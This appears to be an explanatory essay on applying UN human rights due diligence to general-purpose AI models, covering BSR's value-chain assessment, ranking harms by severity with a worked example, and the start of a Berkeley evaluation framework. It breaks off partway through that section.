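# Human rights due diligence for general-purpose AI models

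## What human rights due diligence is, and why foundation models are a hard case

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company works out how its business may harm people's rights, acts on what it learns, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. The standard description is in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles for governments and companies, usually called the UN Guiding Principles. Most of the UN's examples come from factories, mines and farms, where a company can usually find out who works there, who lives nearby and what might go wrong. It is not obvious that the same process would work for an AI model that anyone can put to almost any use.

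### The three pillars

Human rights treaties bind states but, with few exceptions, put no direct legal duties on companies. What a company owes to the people its business harms was therefore long disputed. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked the Secretary-General to appoint someone to settle the question, and he appointed John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard. Ruggie held 47 consultations and expert meetings over six years, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014). The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the resulting Guiding Principles on 16 June 2011.

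Ruggie divided the work into three "pillars". States have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, regulators and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. People who suffer harm need access to remedy, through the courts or a complaints procedure run by a state or a company. Remedy can be money, an apology, the return of what someone lost, or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again.

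The change of word from "duty" to "responsibility" is deliberate. A state's duty is a matter of international law, whereas a company's responsibility is a standard of expected conduct. That standard applies whether or not the state fulfils its duty, so a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the local government never enforces its labour laws. The standard does not require companies to promote rights or do good works, but companies cannot use good works to make up for harm either. As the United Nations put it in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to the principles, there is no equivalent of a carbon offset for harm to human rights. A developer whose model helps doctors reach a diagnosis cannot use that benefit to offset the harm done when the same model reveals people's home addresses.

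### Not a treaty, but not quite voluntary

States cannot ratify the UN Guiding Principles, which, under Ruggie's text, create no new obligations in international law. The United Nations nevertheless rejects the view that they are merely voluntary, on several grounds. National law already covers part of what the principles require, in areas such as workplace safety and discrimination. Companies can write the rest into enforceable contracts. And a company that ignores the principles may have to answer to its employees, customers and investors in what the UN office calls the "court of public opinion".

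This answer is slightly overstated. Laws and contracts bind companies only where a legislature has passed the law or the parties have signed the contract. Elsewhere, companies face only pressure, which some feel much more than others.

More of human rights due diligence has become legally binding. The law firm Freshfields lists the EU's AI Act, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and national supply chain laws as sources of due diligence obligations that cover certain AI-related risks. The most detailed guidance on AI is still voluntary. It is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Due diligence may help a company show that it took every reasonable step, but the commentary to Principle 17 includes a warning not to assume that this will clear the company of liability.

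### Which rights

The minimum list is the International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the 1948 Universal Declaration and two 1966 treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Principle 12 also includes the International Labour Organization's basic labour standards, such as those on trade unions, forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work.

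The whole list of rights applies to every company. A clothing firm may not consider only labour rights and ignore privacy. The United Nations reasons that a business can affect practically any right, even one that seems to be the state's responsibility. A company can damage someone's right to a fair trial, for instance, by obstructing evidence or interfering with witnesses. Companies may concentrate on their "salient" rights, the ones most at risk from their business, as long as they monitor the others.

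AI already has a long list of salient human rights risks. *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), sorts the likely harms of generative AI into six groups. They include discriminatory outputs, false information, leaked personal data, sexual images made without the subject's consent, lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think critically.

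### Risk to people and risk to the company

Businesses used the phrase "due diligence" long before Ruggie did. A firm that wants to buy another firm first goes through its books, looking for hidden debts and lawsuits, to protect itself as the buyer. In human rights due diligence, a company looks instead for risks to rightsholders, the people whose rights its activity may affect, whether or not they use its product.

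The risk to people can differ from the risk to the company. A factory owner who locks the fire exits endangers every worker in the building, but the brand that buys from that factory may run very little risk if no inspector or journalist ever goes there. The United Nations allows companies to run human rights due diligence inside their ordinary risk management, but only if that system covers more than dangers to the company itself. The official guide also rules out weighing the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held responsible for it. It puts the severity of a harm ahead of its probability, so companies cannot disregard a grave harm merely because it is unlikely.

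AI policy documents use the word "risk" in several senses. The OECD describes its own sense as "outward-facing", covering harm to people, the environment and society. It contrasts this with the widely used risk standard ISO 31000, under which managing risk means directing and controlling an organisation, and risk can be an opportunity as well as a threat.

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) criticized AI fairness research for a related blind spot, saying it studied the biases of machines more closely than the people those biases hurt. They pointed to a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, which found little discussion of why the bias was harmful, or to whom. They argued that a human rights frame forces researchers to address those questions. They also conceded that the language of rights may not cover some things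 that matter, such as collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth, so they defended respect for rights as necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

### The four steps, in a clothing factory

Principle 17 sets out four steps: assess, act, track and communicate. Principles 18 to 21 cover one step each. The steps are easiest to follow in an ordinary case.

Suppose a clothing retailer orders 50,000 jackets from a factory abroad, then changes the lining two weeks before the shipping date without changing the deadline or the price. To finish on time, the factory keeps its sewers at their machines until midnight. The United Nations cites last-minute changes like this as one way a buyer can contribute to a breach of labour standards.

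**Assess.** The retailer has to find out what harm its business does or might do, directly or through its suppliers. It identifies the people at risk and the rights at stake, and projects how its plans could affect them. Companies often do this in a human rights impact assessment, a study that identifies and ranks the actual and potential harms. The retailer should consult people who know about human rights and talk to the workers who do the sewing. A new shift pattern that looks sensible to a manager may be impossible for a mother of small children or conflict with someone's hours of prayer, and often the only way to learn this is to ask. The assessment should begin early, ideally before a contract fixes the deadlines, and the retailer should repeat it when circumstances change.

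**Act.** The retailer's staff who know about the midnight shifts are probably not in the buying department, which places the orders. Under Principle 19, the findings therefore have to reach people with the authority and budget to act on them. In this case, they might stop late design changes, or pay more and allow more time for them. How much a company must do depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it, and on its leverage, which is its ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. This retailer contributed to the harm, so it should end its own contribution and press the factory owner to address the rest.

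**Track.** Next the retailer checks whether the overtime has fallen. Figures help but can mislead. Workers may report fewer safety breaches because there are fewer, because they have lost faith in the reporting system, or because somebody has frightened them into silence. Principle 20 therefore calls for qualitative evidence as well as numbers, and for feedback from the workers themselves.

**Communicate.** Finally, the retailer should be ready to explain what it has done, especially to the people affected. It need not publish every finding, but it needs to give outsiders enough information to judge whether its response was adequate. Principle 21 calls for formal reports where there is a risk of severe harm.

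Principle 22 covers repair separately. The retailer contributed to the harm, so it should help put it right, perhaps by making sure the workers are paid the overtime they are owed. The OECD's process is much the same, but it adds adopting a company policy at the start and repair at the end, making six steps in all.

None of this is easy, and many clothing companies do it badly. But the retailer in the example has some easily overlooked advantages. It knows what a jacket is for, it can find the building and the few hundred people in it, and it has a contract with the man who locks the doors.

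### Foundation models and their value chain

A foundation model, also called a general-purpose AI model, is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. One customer may use such a model to draft a tenancy agreement, another to tutor a child and a third to sort job applications.

A product's value chain is the series of activities that turns inputs into something of value, together with the organisations that carry them out. It extends from the company both to its suppliers and to those who receive what it makes. A foundation model's value chain consists of suppliers, model developers, product builders, deployers (organisations that use an AI system or offer it to users) and users.

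In BSR's example, a data supplier sells a developer a huge collection of web text. The developer trains a model on it and lets other firms use the model through a programming interface. A software firm builds an app on top that summarises phone calls. A fourth company buys the app and trains its staff to use it, and those employees are the users. However, the OECD stresses that the roles overlap and do not follow one another in a straight line, and BSR notes that OpenAI is at once a supplier, a developer and a deployer.

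### Three difficulties

A developer training a foundation model does not know what people will use it for. This makes the assessment step difficult, because its purpose, according to the commentary to Principle 18, is to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". A developer that starts as early as the UN Guiding Principles recommend cannot yet identify those people or that context, so it has almost nothing to assess. But waiting until the uses are clear means assessing the model after its release.

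The United Nations guide includes products that people "start to use for unintended purposes" among the reasons for a company to reassess its risks. One of its examples is the medical scanner that clinics use to identify female foetuses so that parents can abort them. Foundation models are harder to assess in this way because they have no main purpose, whereas a scanner has one main purpose and a short list of misuses. OECD Watch, a civil society network, welcomed the OECD's guidance but complained that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI".

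The number of people affected is a separate difficulty. A popular model may reach hundreds of millions of users, and its rightsholders also include people who never use it, such as the workers who label its training data, the writers of the text in that data and women whose faces users paste into pornographic images. Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles calls for "meaningful consultation" with those at risk. A developer can't consult 300 million people, and a sample small enough to talk to will tend to miss rare harms. Yet if a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, it harms 3,000 of its 300 million users. Where direct consultation is impossible, the Guiding Principles suggest consulting independent experts and human rights defenders. This is second best for a factory, but it may be most of what the developer of a foundation model can do.

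Several companies can also stand between the model and the harm. BSR imagines a chatbot that gives taxpayers the wrong filing dates. In this example, the data supplier left out relevant information, and the developer made training choices that reduced accuracy somewhat. The firm that built the chatbot rushed the release and skipped tuning that might have helped. The deployer then put the chatbot into a tax-filing tool without telling anyone to check its answers, and the taxpayer believed them. Each company contributed to the harm, and each can blame the others with some justification.

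Clothing firms also have long supply chains, and the UN advises a firm with thousands of suppliers to focus on the areas where the risk of harm is greatest. Ignorance is a poor defence if the firm should reasonably have known about a harm. But a clothing firm mostly examines suppliers it has chosen and pays, while much of the difficulty for a model developer lies downstream, among its customers' customers. The UN Global Compact's guide for businesses, *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, warns that technology companies may overlook their downstream responsibilities.

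### The other way of judging risk

Developers of the most capable models also use an approach that did not come from Ruggie's work. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A capability-threshold framework is a developer's published policy built on such thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. This approach avoids some of the difficulties above, because a developer can test for a dangerous ability without knowing who will use the model, consulting them, or tracing a chain of companies. But a chatbot can give a taxpayer the wrong date without having any dangerous ability. Rights assessments start from people and the harm they may suffer, while capability thresholds start from what the model can do, so there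 is no reason to expect the two approaches to catch the same failures.

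## Finding the harms of a model that has no fixed use

The developer of a foundation model cannot list the model's uses in advance, but governments wrote down people's rights decades ago. An assessor can begin with a right, such as privacy or a fair trial, and work back through the use, the product, the training and the data to find what might harm that right. The UN human rights office took this approach to generative AI in 2023, and BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) extended it to everyone from the data seller to the user.

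### From a list of rights to a list of harms

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a companion guide for staff at AI companies, breaks the work into seven steps. First, the assessors decide what to assess, which may be a model, a product, a single use or a customer. They get the cooperation of the teams involved, gather research and test results, and interview people inside and outside the company. Then they identify the effects on rights, rank them and choose what to do about them.

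The fifth step produces the list of harms. The guide summarizes 29 rights, from life and liberty to internet access, and the assessors ask how the system could affect each one in turn, dropping those that turn out to be irrelevant. They go through every right to find harms they would otherwise miss. An engineer worried about a tool for screening job applications will think of discrimination at once. Seeing freedom of association on the list of rights might also lead the engineer to check whether the tool marks down applicants who mention a trade union.

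Starting from the list of human rights suits a general-purpose model because the list stays the same whatever the product turns out to be. Some harms also follow from features that nearly all generative models share. For example, BSR notes that a model able to generate convincing text, sound and video makes disinformation cheaper to produce, whoever the customer is. An assessor can record such harms before the model has any customers. Other harms depend on the setting, so the assessor has to imagine the model in places where mistakes can do serious harm, such as courts, hospitals and welfare offices, and consider the people affected, who are often not the users. If a paralegal uses a model to prepare court papers, the client may lose the case because of a mistake.

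BSR accepts that a broad assessment produces broad statements, such as that a model may leak user data from its training set. This is true of many models, and an engineer can't do much with it until somebody works out how the leak would happen.

BSR also argues that assessors who start from a ready-made taxonomy of AI risks are more likely to miss things, because their own culture and profession affect what they notice. This is only partly right, since the list of human rights is a ready-made taxonomy too. Its advantages over the others are that it is broad, governments rather than AI companies wrote it, and courts and UN committees have spent decades interpreting it, as *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out. But assessors who start from a right still have to imagine how people could be harmed, and a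 team in California will imagine some harms more readily than others.

Allison-Hope and colleagues, a consultant and four people who worked at Google, think the list covers very nearly everything that matters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks both to fundamental rights and to goals such as civic discourse and public health. Allison-Hope and colleagues call the separate goals needless duplication, because an assessor can tie each one to a particular right, such as the right to vote or the right to health. BSR, however, warns that a framework built around individuals may not adequately address effects on society as a whole.

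A single fake photograph doesn't deprive anyone of access to information, but millions of them may leave people unable to trust any photograph. BSR calls harms that build up like this "cumulative impacts" and asks assessors to anticipate them. An assessor who goes down a list of rights looking for a victim could still easily miss them.

### The B-Tech papers

B-Tech is a project of the UN human rights office that works out how technology companies should apply the UN Guiding Principles. Its three 2023 papers on generative AI followed six months of research and consultation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*. The main paper argued for using the UN Guiding Principles to govern the technology and made recommendations to lawmakers, standard setters, companies and civil society. Another described what companies were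 already doing.

The third paper, the UN B-Tech Project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, is the one later assessors built on. It covers harms from the development, deployment and use of generative AI and groups them by the human right at stake. Engineers more often group harms by what went wrong in the model, such as bias, toxic language or "hallucination" (invented facts).

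The headings an assessor uses affect which harms they notice. Hallucination is a single entry on an engineer's list, but a list organized by rights divides it into several harms with different victims. An invented filing date interferes with a taxpayer's access to information, an invented dose endangers a patient's health, and an invented criminal record may keep an applicant from getting a job. A developer that measures only its model's overall error rate will not learn which of these people it is hurting. Articles in the Universal Declaration or in treaties also define what each right protects. The articles on privacy include Article 12 of the Universal Declaration and Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

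B-Tech intended its work for companies throughout the AI value chain: suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, firms involved in a system's life cycle, and those who use or operate it. BSR later divided the chain into five groups.

BSR worked with B-Tech on all three papers and calls them the theoretical foundation of its own assessment. B-Tech staff and Dunstan Allison-Hope, the lead author of *Ten Insights*, then commented on that assessment. These documents mostly agree, but a small group of people worked on them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method works.

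### The 2025 assessment of the value chain

BSR drew on desk research and on confidential assessments of generative AI products that it had carried out over the previous two years. It also interviewed researchers, civil society organisations and industry people from every part of the value chain. Its list of rights went beyond the minimum in Principle 12 of the UN Guiding Principles, adding those in the treaties on racial discrimination, women, torture, migrant workers, disabled people and children.

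For each of the five groups in the chain, BSR set out "risk pathways", the acts and omissions through which that group can end up harming someone:

- Suppliers may sell data that is biased, badly documented or full of personal details, and may underpay the workers who label it.
- Model developers may build weak safeguards, keep important information secret or release a model too openly. They may also rely on tests that measure what a model can do rather than what it does to people.
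- Product builders may tune the model carelessly, or give nobody a way to report a problem.
- Deployers may put the product where no human can check its answers in time, or leave their staff untrained.
- Users may misuse the product deliberately, or simply believe it.

BSR left out the suppliers of chips and data centres, while noting that they carry serious human rights risks of their own.

The assessment then lists 18 risks under six headings, each heading a right or a group of rights.

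| Rights | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| Equality and nondiscrimination | Hateful or stereotyped outputs; groups shown too often, too rarely or wrongly; bias in decisions such as hiring; poor service for some groups, such as speakers of less common languages |
| Access to information | Invented facts; deliberate disinformation; a flood of synthetic content |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data; analysis that exposes people's private lives; sexual images made without consent |
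| Economic, social and cultural rights | Lost jobs; use of creative work without payment; cyberattacks and fraud |
| Bodily integrity | Incitement to violence; help with attacks on individuals; failures of critical systems such as power supply |
| Freedom of thought and opinion | Decline in critical thinking; personalised nudging |

Most of these risks are familiar to people who follow AI, and BSR acknowledges that other taxonomies already contained many or all of them. It claims to add to those taxonomies by describing the risks in terms of rights and linking each one to the decisions of each group in the chain.

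The list is also less complete than one might expect from the method. BSR's description of users mentions people who killed themselves after conversations with companion chatbots, but none of the 18 risks covers this. The 18 also omit the pay and working conditions of data labellers, which BSR includes in the suppliers' pathways and in its recommendations. Assessors who went through the rights to life, health and fair working conditions one by one should have produced an entry for each. BSR reasonably describes the list as illustrative, but assessors can evidently miss harms even when they work from a complete list of rights.

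### One right followed through the chain

The most useful part of the assessment examines each risk group by group. It gives three such examples for privacy, which BSR defines as the right to control information about oneself and who may see it. Like most examples in the assessment, they are invented.

In the first, a developer trains a chatbot on data that contains addresses, bank details and passwords, and the chatbot reveals some of them when a user asks about a particular person. The supplier sold the data without removing the personal details. The model developer did not use differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one record can affect the model. The product builder did not prohibit requests such as "tell me where Jane Doe lives". The user kept asking until the chatbot revealed the information. BSR lists nothing for the deployer, because in a consumer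 chatbot the product builder and the deployer are the same company.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given training result by a factor of at most e^ε. This is weaker than BSR's claim that the technique would ensure that no personal information ends up in the model. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value protects people better but usually makes the model less accurate. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the model would be much the same with or without Jane Doe's record. But the guarantee weakens when the same information appears in more records. If her address appears in 200 records, the factor becomes e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer protects it.

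Jane Doe may never have used the chatbot, has no contract with any of the companies, and probably doesn't know that her address was in the data. A developer that surveys its users to learn about harm is unlikely to hear from her.

Several companies could have prevented the leak, but some were much better placed to do so than others. A supplier that removes the address protects Jane Doe from every model trained on that data. A product builder that forbids a certain kind of question protects her in only one product, and only until a user finds another way to ask. Such rules also block innocent questions. BSR's suggested policies include one against "tell me about Jane Doe," which is an ordinary question if she is a senator.

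In the second example, the security service of an authoritarian state buys an analytics tool and uses it to search camera footage for signs of a banned minority religion. A supplier had provided images that could identify individuals. The model developer had given the tool's builder access to the model without checking the firm, which had a history of selling to authoritarian governments. Employees of the security service then save the data to their own devices. The model works as it should, so better training would not have helped, and the developer needed to check its customer instead.

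In the third, users make sexual images of real children. The supplier failed to remove abuse material from its data, or mixed pictures of children with sexual ones, so the model learned to combine them. The model developer did some safety training but never tested whether determined users could get around it. The product builder did not filter requests, and the deployer provided no way to report the images.

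### How much the model developer can fix

BSR's main finding is that comprehensively mitigating risk at the level of the foundation model "may not be possible" and, as a separate claim, that it may not be "appropriate".

The claim about possibility rests on the limits of the developer's knowledge and control. The developer can't foresee the uses of its model and has no particular expertise in medicine, tax or the other fields in which people will use it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it also loses control of it, because others can remove the safeguards and share the modified version.

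The claim about appropriateness is that harm depends on the setting. A chatbot for small children should never produce the sentence "I will kill you", but a novelist's writing tool may need to. Training the model to refuse that sentence everywhere would protect the children but make the novelist's tool worse. A model that blocks all hateful language is also useless to the moderators who have to find it and the researchers who study it. Removing too much abusive language from the training data may even leave a model unable to recognise abuse. The argument is a good one when applied to words, and it would be hard to list sentences that are harmful in every setting.

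Only the developer can change the underlying model for everybody. A product builder can tune its own version or add a filter, but that helps only its own customers. If 2,000 firms build on a model and 95% of them add a good filter against sexual images of real people, anyone who wants to make such images can still use the other 100 firms' products.

Many of BSR's other findings in the assessment support the same conclusion. Small product builders often cannot afford proper safety work, and deployers may lack the technical skill for it. Once a model developer has made a sale, it has no commercial need to talk to the companies further down the supply chain. Retraining is so expensive that a flaw the model learned from bad data is likely to stay. Allison-Hope and colleagues observe that a developer has more insight into, and leverage over, how its model is designed than when and where others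 deploy it. This is a reason to expect a great deal of developers on design without blaming them for everything deployers do.

The argument from setting also does not cover all the harms on BSR's list. No legitimate product needs to produce sexual images of real children or a private person's bank password, so a developer that trains its model to refuse these takes nothing away from the novelist. Where the setting does matter, the developer can train the model to be strict by default and relax particular limits for a customer with a good reason, such as a firm that moderates content.

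The point about downloadable models is weaker still, because the developer decides whether to publish the model. A developer that cannot repair the safeguards after release has more reason to test the model thoroughly first, or to keep it closed. BSR partly accepts this, since it describes open release as irreversible and suggests releasing models in phases.

The finding is only that a developer cannot deal with *every* risk. That is correct, and it still leaves room to ask a lot of developers, although a developer looking for an excuse could easily read it as permission to leave safety to its customers. Both times BSR makes the argument, it links to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which is a developer's account of its own model. The argument may still be sound, but developers have an obvious interest in it.

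The three privacy examples suggest a better division of the work. The model developer should deal with outputs that are harmful in every setting, such as the images of children. When the harm depends on the setting, as with questions about Jane Doe, product builders and deployers have to do more, using what the developer tells them about the model. When the model works properly but the customer is dangerous, as in the surveillance case, the developer has to control access.

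BSR's seven recommendations to model developers cover the last two of these better than the first:

- Set standards for the training data they buy, including standards on privacy.
- Publish documentation with each model, covering its purpose, tests, safeguards and known risks.
- Write guidance for product builders, and consider making compliance with it a condition of the contract.
- Include the labour conditions of data workers in human rights assessments.
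- Decide carefully how openly to release a model, perhaps screening the firms that want access.
- Work closely with product builders on risks that come to light in particular uses.
- Pay for research into the effects of training models on synthetic data.

Other advice applies to everyone in the chain, such as examining business partners' human rights records and going beyond the usual check against sanctions lists.

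Most of BSR's recommendations are sensible, but they largely concern documents, contracts and conversations. None sets a minimum standard that the model itself must meet before release. BSR would base minimum safety thresholds on the use and field of application, so a model with no fixed use has no threshold of its own. The recommendations also leave a gap on privacy. BSR faults the developer in the leaked-address example for training the model without a privacy technique, but its recommendations to developers mention privacy only in connection with buying data.

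### Who took part in the consultation

Assessors can check a list of harms by asking the people who might suffer them, which is different from asking experts. BSR's *Stakeholder Engagement* (2023) points out that a civil society organisation may know a great deal about rightsholders without being one itself.

For the 2025 assessment, BSR consulted academics, technical experts, responsible AI practitioners and digital rights organisations. It does not give the number of interviews or report speaking to anyone as a member of an affected group. It justifies relying on experts by citing the enormous number of people affected and the UN Guiding Principles, which allow consulting experts as a fallback. BSR's companion guide distinguishes a "human rights assessment" from a "human rights *impact* assessment", which usually goes deeper and involves the affected people directly. By that standard, the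 2025 study is the lighter kind.

Nobody can interview billions of people, but some groups of rightsholders are fairly small and easy to find. Data labellers, for example, work for companies that the model developers pay, and illustrators have professional associations. In one of BSR's own examples, speakers of Palestinian Arabic get wrong answers about government benefits because the developer tested its chatbot only in Standard Arabic, English and other European languages. A few dozen conversations in Ramallah would show whether that happens and how it affects people. Talking to labellers might also have put their working conditions on the list of 18 risks.

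BSR suggests that companies reach affected people through existing user research. This is cheap and much better than nothing, but it reaches only users. A company is more likely to learn of somebody in Jane Doe's position through a privacy regulator, a lawyer or a complaints channel open to the public.

A company can also consult people to look good and then carry on as before. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Practical Framework for Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in AI development*, written for human rights impact assessments of AI systems, warns of this "participation washing". It also notes that participants increasingly want evidence that their time and effort will lead to concrete results. There is plenty of written guidance on consultation, but *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found disconnects between that guidance and current practice.

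BSR depends on large technology companies, which matters when judging its conclusion that model developers cannot be expected to prevent every harm. Its members include more than 100 of the largest technology companies, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. One person from OpenAI and two from Google gave input on the assessment, as did staff of two civil society groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. But the assessment also criticises developers for secrecy and for an "arms race" that leaves too little time for safety checks.

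A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. The study draws on confidential product assessments, and most of its examples are hypothetical, so readers cannot tell which of the 18 risks BSR saw in real products and which it identified by reasoning alone.

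## Ranking harms by severity and measuring them in a model's outputs

A company with a list of 18 risks still has to decide which to deal with first. In ordinary risk management, it would multiply each event's severity by its likelihood and start with the highest score. The UN Guiding Principles instead put a harm's severity well ahead of its likelihood. This rule suits a factory but is much harder to apply to a model with no fixed use.

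### Scale, scope and remediability

Severity has three parts. Scale is how serious the harm is for the person who suffers it. Scope is how many people suffer it. Remediability is how far a harmed person can return to the position they were in before. For example, it is easier to remedy the harm when a chatbot reveals someone's password than when it reveals that they have HIV, because they can change the password in a minute but nobody can make their neighbours forget the diagnosis.

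According to the United Nations guide, a harm can be severe on any one of these grounds, although they often occur together. Compensation makes a harm more remediable only as far as it restores what the victim lost. A refund restores a stolen $50, but no payment can bring back a child who has died, however much the company owes the family.

Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. The UN's example is a group of unfairly dismissed workers. If the employer takes too long to put things right, the workers may move away to find other jobs, which makes it harder to reinstate them. Sexual images made with AI are a more extreme case. A website may be able to delete the only copy of an image on the first day, but there may be thousands of copies a month later.

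A company ranks each harm relative to the others on its own list, whereas some capability-threshold frameworks define severe harm in absolute terms. It ranks harms rather than rights because human rights law has no hierarchy of rights. Whether a breach of privacy comes before a breach of the right to education therefore depends on how grave each breach is. Companies should also consider who the victims are, since a delay in addressing a harm may hurt children or a persecuted minority more than other people.

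Principle 24 only sets the order in which a company addresses its harms. Once it has dealt with the worst, it has to move on to the next worst, and so on.

The rule that a low probability cannot excuse a company from dealing with a grave harm goes too far if taken literally, because almost any product has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody. Under the United Nations guide, whether a company may delay dealing with a possible harm depends largely on whether anyone could repair it afterwards. The guide also allows that probability may help to set the order in which companies deal with harms "in some circumstances", but it does not list them. A sensible reading is that companies can use likelihood to rank harms of similar severity, but not to push a grave harm to the bottom of the list.

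### A worked example

Suppose testers find two faults in a company's general-purpose chatbot. It gives the wrong tax filing date, which could cost 50 million people a $20 late fee each, though the company could refund the fees. It also misstates the safe dose of a painkiller, which could leave 2,000 people with permanent kidney damage. The testers estimate a 90% chance that the wrong date will cause its full harm and a 10% chance that the wrong dose will. A staff economist values each case of kidney damage at $300,000.

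| | Late fees | Kidney damage |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 50 million | 2,000 |
| Loss per person | $20 | $300,000 |
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Expected loss | $900 million | $60 million |
| Can the company repair it? | Yes | No |

The late fees rank first by headcount, outnumbering the kidney damage by 25,000 to one. They also rank first by expected loss, which is the number of people times the loss per person times the probability. Even if the kidney damage were certain, its expected loss would be only $600 million.

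The severity rule puts the kidney damage first, but not automatically. A harm can be severe on scope alone, so the late fees may also qualify, and the UN offers no formula for weighing 50 million small losses against 2,000 cases of kidney damage. The clause about delay helps decide the order, because the company can refund $20 with interest next year but can never undo the kidney damage.

The economist might reply that the calculation should exclude any loss the company will repair. If refunds recover 95% of the late fees, the remaining expected loss is $45 million, and the kidney damage then ranks first. Expected loss and the severity rule therefore disagree partly because the original calculation counted a repairable loss as permanent.

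But if the chance of the dosing error causing harm is 1% instead of 10%, its expected loss falls to $6 million and the late fees rank first again. The order under the severity rule doesn't change. The two methods disagree mainly about grave harms that are unlikely to happen. Expected loss also depends heavily on the price the economist puts on kidney damage. At any price above $4.5 million a case, the kidney damage would have ranked first in the original calculation, before any refunds.

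The company could probably correct both errors in an afternoon, and it should. The order matters when the same engineers have to make both repairs.

### Benefits, and rights that conflict

The rule against offsetting harm with good works, from the commentary to Principle 11 in the United Nations text, also applies here. If the same chatbot also helps five million people spot an illness early, the company still has to deal with the kidney damage. The people who gain are mostly not the people who get hurt, and a right would protect people very little if it gave way whenever enough others benefited.

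The rule still allows a company to sell a useful product that will hurt somebody, as carmakers do. The company has to reduce the harm as far as it can and then provide a remedy for any harm it could not avoid. But a developer also has to decide whether to release the model at all, and it can hardly do that without considering benefits. The UN Guiding Principles do not specify how much remaining harm is too much.

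Harms are harder to rank when protecting one right can threaten another. A chatbot that answers every question improves access to information, but some of its answers will help people hurt others. BSR's method for such cases, which it calls "counterbalancing", aims to protect both rights as fully as possible, using tests from international human rights law.

If a developer wants to stop its chatbot from helping stalkers track their partners' phones, the restriction must be *legitimate*, meaning that it serves a proper purpose and addresses a precise threat. Preventing stalking qualifies, but avoiding "sensitive topics" is too vague. The restriction must also be *necessary and proportionate*, so the developer should use it only if nothing else would work and choose the least intrusive version. A ban on all questions about phone tracking would fail this requirement because it would also keep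 victims from finding out whether someone is tracking them. The chatbot could instead refuse to explain how to hide a tracking app but still explain how to find one. The restriction must also be *nondiscriminatory*, which it would not be if the chatbot helped victims who write in English but refused those who write in Hindi.

BSR adds that when a company cannot uphold the exact right, it should look for another way to protect the principle behind it. The United Nations guide gives an example from outside AI, in which some companies set up parallel ways of talking to their workers in countries that restrict freedom of association.

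Somebody loses something in both offsetting and counterbalancing, but a company that offsets can stop once the total is positive, whereas a company that counterbalances has to show that it looked for a less harmful option. That requirement constrains the company, although two honest assessors could apply all these tests and still disagree. Counterbalancing also applies only to rights that can be limited. Most can, but the bans on torture and slavery are absolute.

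*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a reason for caution about letting a model settle these conflicts. The study tested 11 models on 1,152 synthetic scenarios, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration in eight languages. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than limits on civil and political rights, although neither group ranks above the other in law. They also endorsed limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, and prompting easily changed their answers.

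### Why the ranking breaks down for foundation models

BSR had trouble with every criterion when it tried to rank harms across the whole generative AI value chain. It judged that scope is almost always very large because so many people use the products. Scope cannot help rank harms if nearly all of them get the top mark.

BSR considered scale and remediability only at a high level because both vary too much with context. For example, "invented facts" is one entry on its list of risks, but an invented fact may lead to a wrong answer in a pub quiz or to a patient's death, so the entry has no single scale.

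BSR also found likelihood less informative for a whole value chain than for a specific product. It could say only that bad actors will certainly try to exploit generative AI, that the products have already produced many harmful outputs, and that new harms will appear as the uses expand. These points are true, but they apply to almost every harm on the list.

Part of the difficulty with scope comes from BSR's own guidance, which defines scope as the number of people a harm affects but suggests estimating it from the number of users. The number of users is closer to the number of people who *could* be affected. Suppose a model has 300 million users. A fault that harms one user in ten hurts 30 million people, and a fault that harms one in ten million hurts 30. An assessor who counts users would rate the scope of both as "very large". To tell them apart, someone has to pick a particular use and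 measure how often and how badly the model's outputs go wrong.

### The Berkeley framework

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a three-stage method for ranking harms by severity and measuring them in a model's outputs.

The evaluators first choose a task by taking a real setting, such as lending or content moderation, and tracing how a model's outputs there could affect people's rights. They prioritize tasks that are common or that affect many people or vulnerable groups.

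Next, the evaluators design metrics. They use the share of bad outputs as a proxy for likelihood, and a score for how bad each output is as a proxy for scale. For scope, they check whether the model's outputs are worse for some groups than others. They leave out remediability because it depends on whoever is using the model.

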